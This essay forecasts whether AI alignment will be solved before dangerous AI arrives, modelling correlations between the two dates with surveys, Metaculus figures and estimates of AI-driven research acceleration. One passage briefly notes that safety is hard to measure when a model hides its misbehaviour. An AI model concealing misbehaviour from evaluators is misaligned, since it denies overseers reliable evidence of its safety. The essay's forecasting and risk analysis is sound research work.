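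Neither milestone is C. A weak AGI might not be able to cause a catastrophe, and in late October 2025 Metaculus had a median of 32.8 months between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. Suppose the gap between alignment and weak AGI has a standard deviation of five years. A 1% chance that alignment comes first then implies that it arrives 11.6 years after weak AGI on average. If C comes 32.8 months after weak AGI, alignment arrives 8.9 years after C on average, and the probability that it arrives before C is about 4%. The question also counts only recognised solutions, and recognition could come years after the method. Both adjustments raise the estimate, but it is still not encouraging.

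Published forecasts help estimate the spread of the capability date. The October 2025 forecast for general AI had a median of June 2033, and its middle half ran from October 2028 to June 2045. In order, those dates are about 3, 7.6 and 19.6 years after the forecast. Each wait is about 2.6 times the one before, so a lognormal distribution with a log spread of 1.4 fits all three. The forecast still leaves alignment's date largely open. If alignment's wait has a log spread of 1.0 and alignment has a 10% chance of arriving first, its median date would be 2095 with independent waits and 2049 with a correlation of 0.8 between their logs.

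### Averages of many people's beliefs

One entry in a 2023 essay contest on AI risk, by a modeller with a background in health economics, came closer to modelling the whole race between alignment and dangerous AI. It built on a model by Joe Carlsmith that multiplies the probabilities of several steps toward catastrophe but gives no date for alignment. The modeller argued that the date matters because alignment could eventually be solved but still arrive after dangerous AI.

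The modeller's 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk gave a median date of 2060 for alignment and between 2054 and 2057 for an AI catastrophe, depending on how the question was asked. Based on the medians alone, alignment would arrive a few years too late. The simulation instead drew dates from the survey answers thousands of times and checked whether alignment, an AI catastrophe or an unrelated catastrophe came first. The risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

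Some of that fall came from runs in which a nuclear war or a permanent totalitarian government came first, rather than from success at alignment. The modeller acknowledged that a good part of the probability had moved to other bad outcomes. The simulation also defined alignment very strictly, as a solution that reduces the risk to zero.

The essay describes picking each timeline at random from the survey's answers. It does not make clear whether the alignment date and the catastrophe date in a given run came from the same respondent, which could greatly affect the result. For example, half of the respondents might expect catastrophe in 2045 and alignment in 2050, while the other half expect catastrophe in 2065 and alignment in 2070. If each run takes both dates from one respondent, alignment never comes first. If each run draws the dates separately, a quarter of the runs combine alignment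 in 2050 with catastrophe in 2065, so alignment comes first in those runs even though no respondent expects it to.

In the actual survey, about 20% of responses put alignment strictly before catastrophe, and a few more gave almost the same date for both. Among people who thought alignment possible within a century, 65% expected it to come first. So probably only about a third of respondents thought alignment possible within a century, and the 2060 median presumably leaves out those who gave no date. The modeller treated a missing date as a belief that alignment is impossible.

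The correlation calculated from the 2060 date for alignment, the platform's 10% forecast from the same year, and its 2037 date for AGI could be almost anything, because different people supplied the inputs and nobody reported the spread of the alignment date. If the AGI date has a spread of ten years, the implied correlation is 0.44 when the alignment date has a spread of 20 years, almost exactly zero when that spread is 15, and −0.61 when it is 10.

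The survey asked about both alignment and a test that could show whether an AI is aligned. A comment on *ai risk microdynamics survey*, the call for participants, warned against treating the two as uncorrelated, because a good test would need tools for seeing inside AI systems, and those tools would also help to solve alignment. If each has a 30% chance of arriving in time and either is enough, the chance that at least one does is 51% if they are independent and 30% if they always succeed or fail together. Adding more routes to safety therefore reduces risk much less when the same obstacle could block all of them.

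A February 2026 survey asked 59 leaders and researchers in AI safety about AGI and about the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median answers were 2033 for the year by which AGI has an even chance of arriving and 25% for the risk. People who gave earlier AGI dates tended to give higher risks, with a correlation of −0.25. With 59 respondents, the margin of error runs from roughly −0.48 to just above zero, so the pattern could easily be noise. The Metaculus estimates of risk by arrival period show the same pattern, but their 50% for 2025–29 may be a default value, since the period that ended in 2024 also has 50%.

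Such a survey compares a date with a risk across different people, so even a precise figure from it would not be the correlation in this race. Suppose that every respondent considers the dates of alignment and dangerous AI independent, with the base example's spreads and mean gap, but optimists about technology put both dates early and sceptics put both late. If the central dates vary between people with a spread of five years and always move together, the dates in the pooled forecasts have a correlation of 0.5, even though no respondent believes in any dependence. Conversely, if everyone gave the same medians, the correlation across people could not be calculated, but each of them might believe in a correlation of 0.8.

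An outsider who has no idea which respondent to trust can still use the pooled correlation, as long as they pair it with the wider pooled spreads. The disagreement between respondents then acts like the shared delay in the earlier model, and the success probability stays at 34%, the same as each respondent's own estimate. Combining the pooled correlation of 0.5 with one respondent's five-year spreads would wrongly give 27%.

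### Does automated research help both sides?

Surveys provide little evidence about the correlation, so estimates must rest mostly on arguments about the causes of each date. The most important cause at present is probably the use of AI to do AI research.

METR looked for this effect at Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when they include other companies' models. Anthropic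 redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Uncertainty about how much alignment and capability research will both speed up creates a positive correlation between the two dates, but a speedup changes their order only if one side gains more than the other. Suppose that at the current pace alignment is 8 years away and dangerous AI is 10. If capability research doubles in speed but alignment research goes only 1.4 times as fast, dangerous AI takes 5 years and alignment takes 5.7, so dangerous AI arrives first. In this example, alignment research has to go more than 1.6 times as fast to stay ahead.

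Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that AI may accelerate safety research less than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure. An AI can improve a program quickly when a test shows whether each change worked. It is much harder to tell whether a model has become safer, especially if the model tries to hide its misbehaviour. Much of the evidence on acceleration comes from tasks with clear answers, which is consistent with this argument.

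Capability research may be losing some of that advantage. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. If so, the next stage of capability research might need the same difficult judgements that alignment research needs now, which would bring the speeds of the two closer together.

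The forum post *why would ai companies use human level ai to do alignment* offers an optimistic reply to the fear that automated research will leave no time for alignment, arguing that the same automated researchers can work on alignment too. The post acknowledges that success depends on how hard alignment is compared with advancing capabilities. Its author thinks a pause of even a few years at roughly human-level AI would help massively but is unlikely. People at the February 2026 summit where the 59 respondents met were still debating whether automated alignment research is a real strategy or only a hope.

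Measurement could narrow this disagreement. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies compare how well AI performs on safety and capability research, ask staff in both areas how much AI speeds them up, and run more expensive randomised trials with and without AI help. In March 2026 they found little data on whether safety teams gain as much as others. In the example above, such data would show whether alignment research was getting the 1.6-times speed-up it needs. A forecaster would learn more from this than from another survey of AGI dates.

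### Causes that tie the dates together or pull them apart

A lack of alignment could slow AI progress. In the AI Futures Project's August forecasts, Brendan Halstead thought it plausible that "epistemics and alignment" would be the bottleneck for automated coding. Such problems have already limited how much AI speeds up programmers. If epistemics and alignment improve more slowly than technical skill, progress could slow once they become the main obstacle.

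A simple model shows that the positive correlation this argument implies may not change the odds at all. Suppose dangerous AI cannot arrive until AI is aligned enough to be useful, and that this always happens two years before alignment is good enough for A. In the base example, with otherwise independent dates, this bottleneck delays dangerous AI whenever it would have come more than two years before A, but only until two years before A, so the order of the two dates never changes. The correlation still rises from zero to 0.67, and the mean date for dangerous AI moves from 2034 to slightly after alignment's mean of 2037.

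The success probability is still 34%, because the bottleneck never delays dangerous AI until after A. It only shortens the gap when dangerous AI comes first, for example from eight years to two. Putting the new means, spreads and correlation into the normal formula would give 54%, which is far too high, because the bottleneck also changes the shape of the joint distribution. If a useful system needed the full standard of alignment, dangerous AI could never arrive before A. The value of the argument therefore depends on how close "useful" is to "safe", and a system can be very useful for research but unsafe to trust with more power.

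Capability and alignment research may also become harder for the same reason. In a forum exchange about how much labour alignment will take, one participant argued that if researchers can learn little about larger systems from small experiments and theory, extra effort will bring smaller returns in both. Alignment would then be harder if AI progress is slow and easier if it is fast. The participant thought that accounting for this should make people's estimates more extreme in whichever direction they already leaned, which matches the sign rule of the normal model.

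The other participant mostly agreed about the common cause but suggested that intelligence might have a small, simple core that someone could largely work out from first principles. In that case, dangerous AI could come early and alignment would be harder, which would move the two dates in opposite directions.

Adding a 20% chance of a simple core that brings dangerous AI forward by five years and pushes alignment back by five lowers the overall correlation in the base example from 0.5 to 0.29. In the normal model with fixed means, a lower correlation would make success more likely, because alignment is behind on average. Here the probability of success falls from 27% to 22%, because the added possibility also widens the average gap. A forecaster who accounted only for the change in correlation would wrongly conclude that success had become more likely.

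The takeoff model from the research group Epoch AI already lets users include judgements like these by setting rank correlations between its inputs. A rank correlation measures how closely the order of one quantity's values matches the order of another's, ignoring their sizes. In the normal model, a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.48, so the two measures are nearly interchangeable there. Adding an alignment date to a model of this kind, and linking it to the inputs that drive capability, would probably be better than choosing a single rho for the two dates, because the modelled causes would determine both the correlation and the marginals.

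A positive correlation seems considerably more likely than a negative one, because automation, shared obstacles and the bottleneck all suggest it and only the simple core suggests the opposite. Any particular size is much harder to defend. An answer between 60% and 80% to the question about medians would be reasonable. The low end implies a correlation of about 0.3 and a 30% probability of success in the base example, and the high end implies about 0.8 and 17%. At a correlation of 0.5, moving alignment's mean date three years later lowers the probability from 27% to 12%. Studying the alignment date would therefore reduce the uncertainty at least as much as studying the correlation.

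### When the capability date moves

Forecasts of the capability date have recently moved much earlier. Before the assessment of Anthropic, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project, gave a 50% chance that AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI that could automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

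They estimated that the assessment implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. Several simple extrapolations then put the AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and their full model, restricted to runs that matched the new estimate, gave a median of February 2027. Cotra (2026) goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, where a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

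Others expected slower progress. The February survey's median of 2033 was for AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical ones, and several respondents said they gave later dates because physical jobs require robots. The respondents also answered nine months before the assessment appeared. Neither milestone is quite the same as C, but AI that automates all white-collar work is probably close enough to C to be dangerous if misaligned.

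Suppose dangerous AI has a median wait of one year and alignment has a median wait of eight years, as in the earlier lognormal example, both with a log spread of 1.0. Alignment comes first 7% of the time if the waits are independent, 2% at a log correlation of 0.5, and about 0.05% at 0.8. A forecaster who has just moved the capability date this close without changing the alignment date should be careful with the last figure, because it assumes the dates are strongly correlated even though the forecaster moved only one of them.

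If news about the shared pace of research halves the expected wait for dangerous AI, a log correlation of 0.8 with equal log spreads implies that the expected wait for alignment should fall from eight years to 4.6. If the two waits are independent, it should stay at eight. Anyone who revised a capability date in November can check how much they also revised their alignment date. Lifland and colleagues wrote that companies are not on track to align an AI that replaces their researchers, and called for an urgent pause or slowdown. A forecaster who thinks the acceleration has brought dangerous AI much closer and alignment only a little closer would recommend the same.
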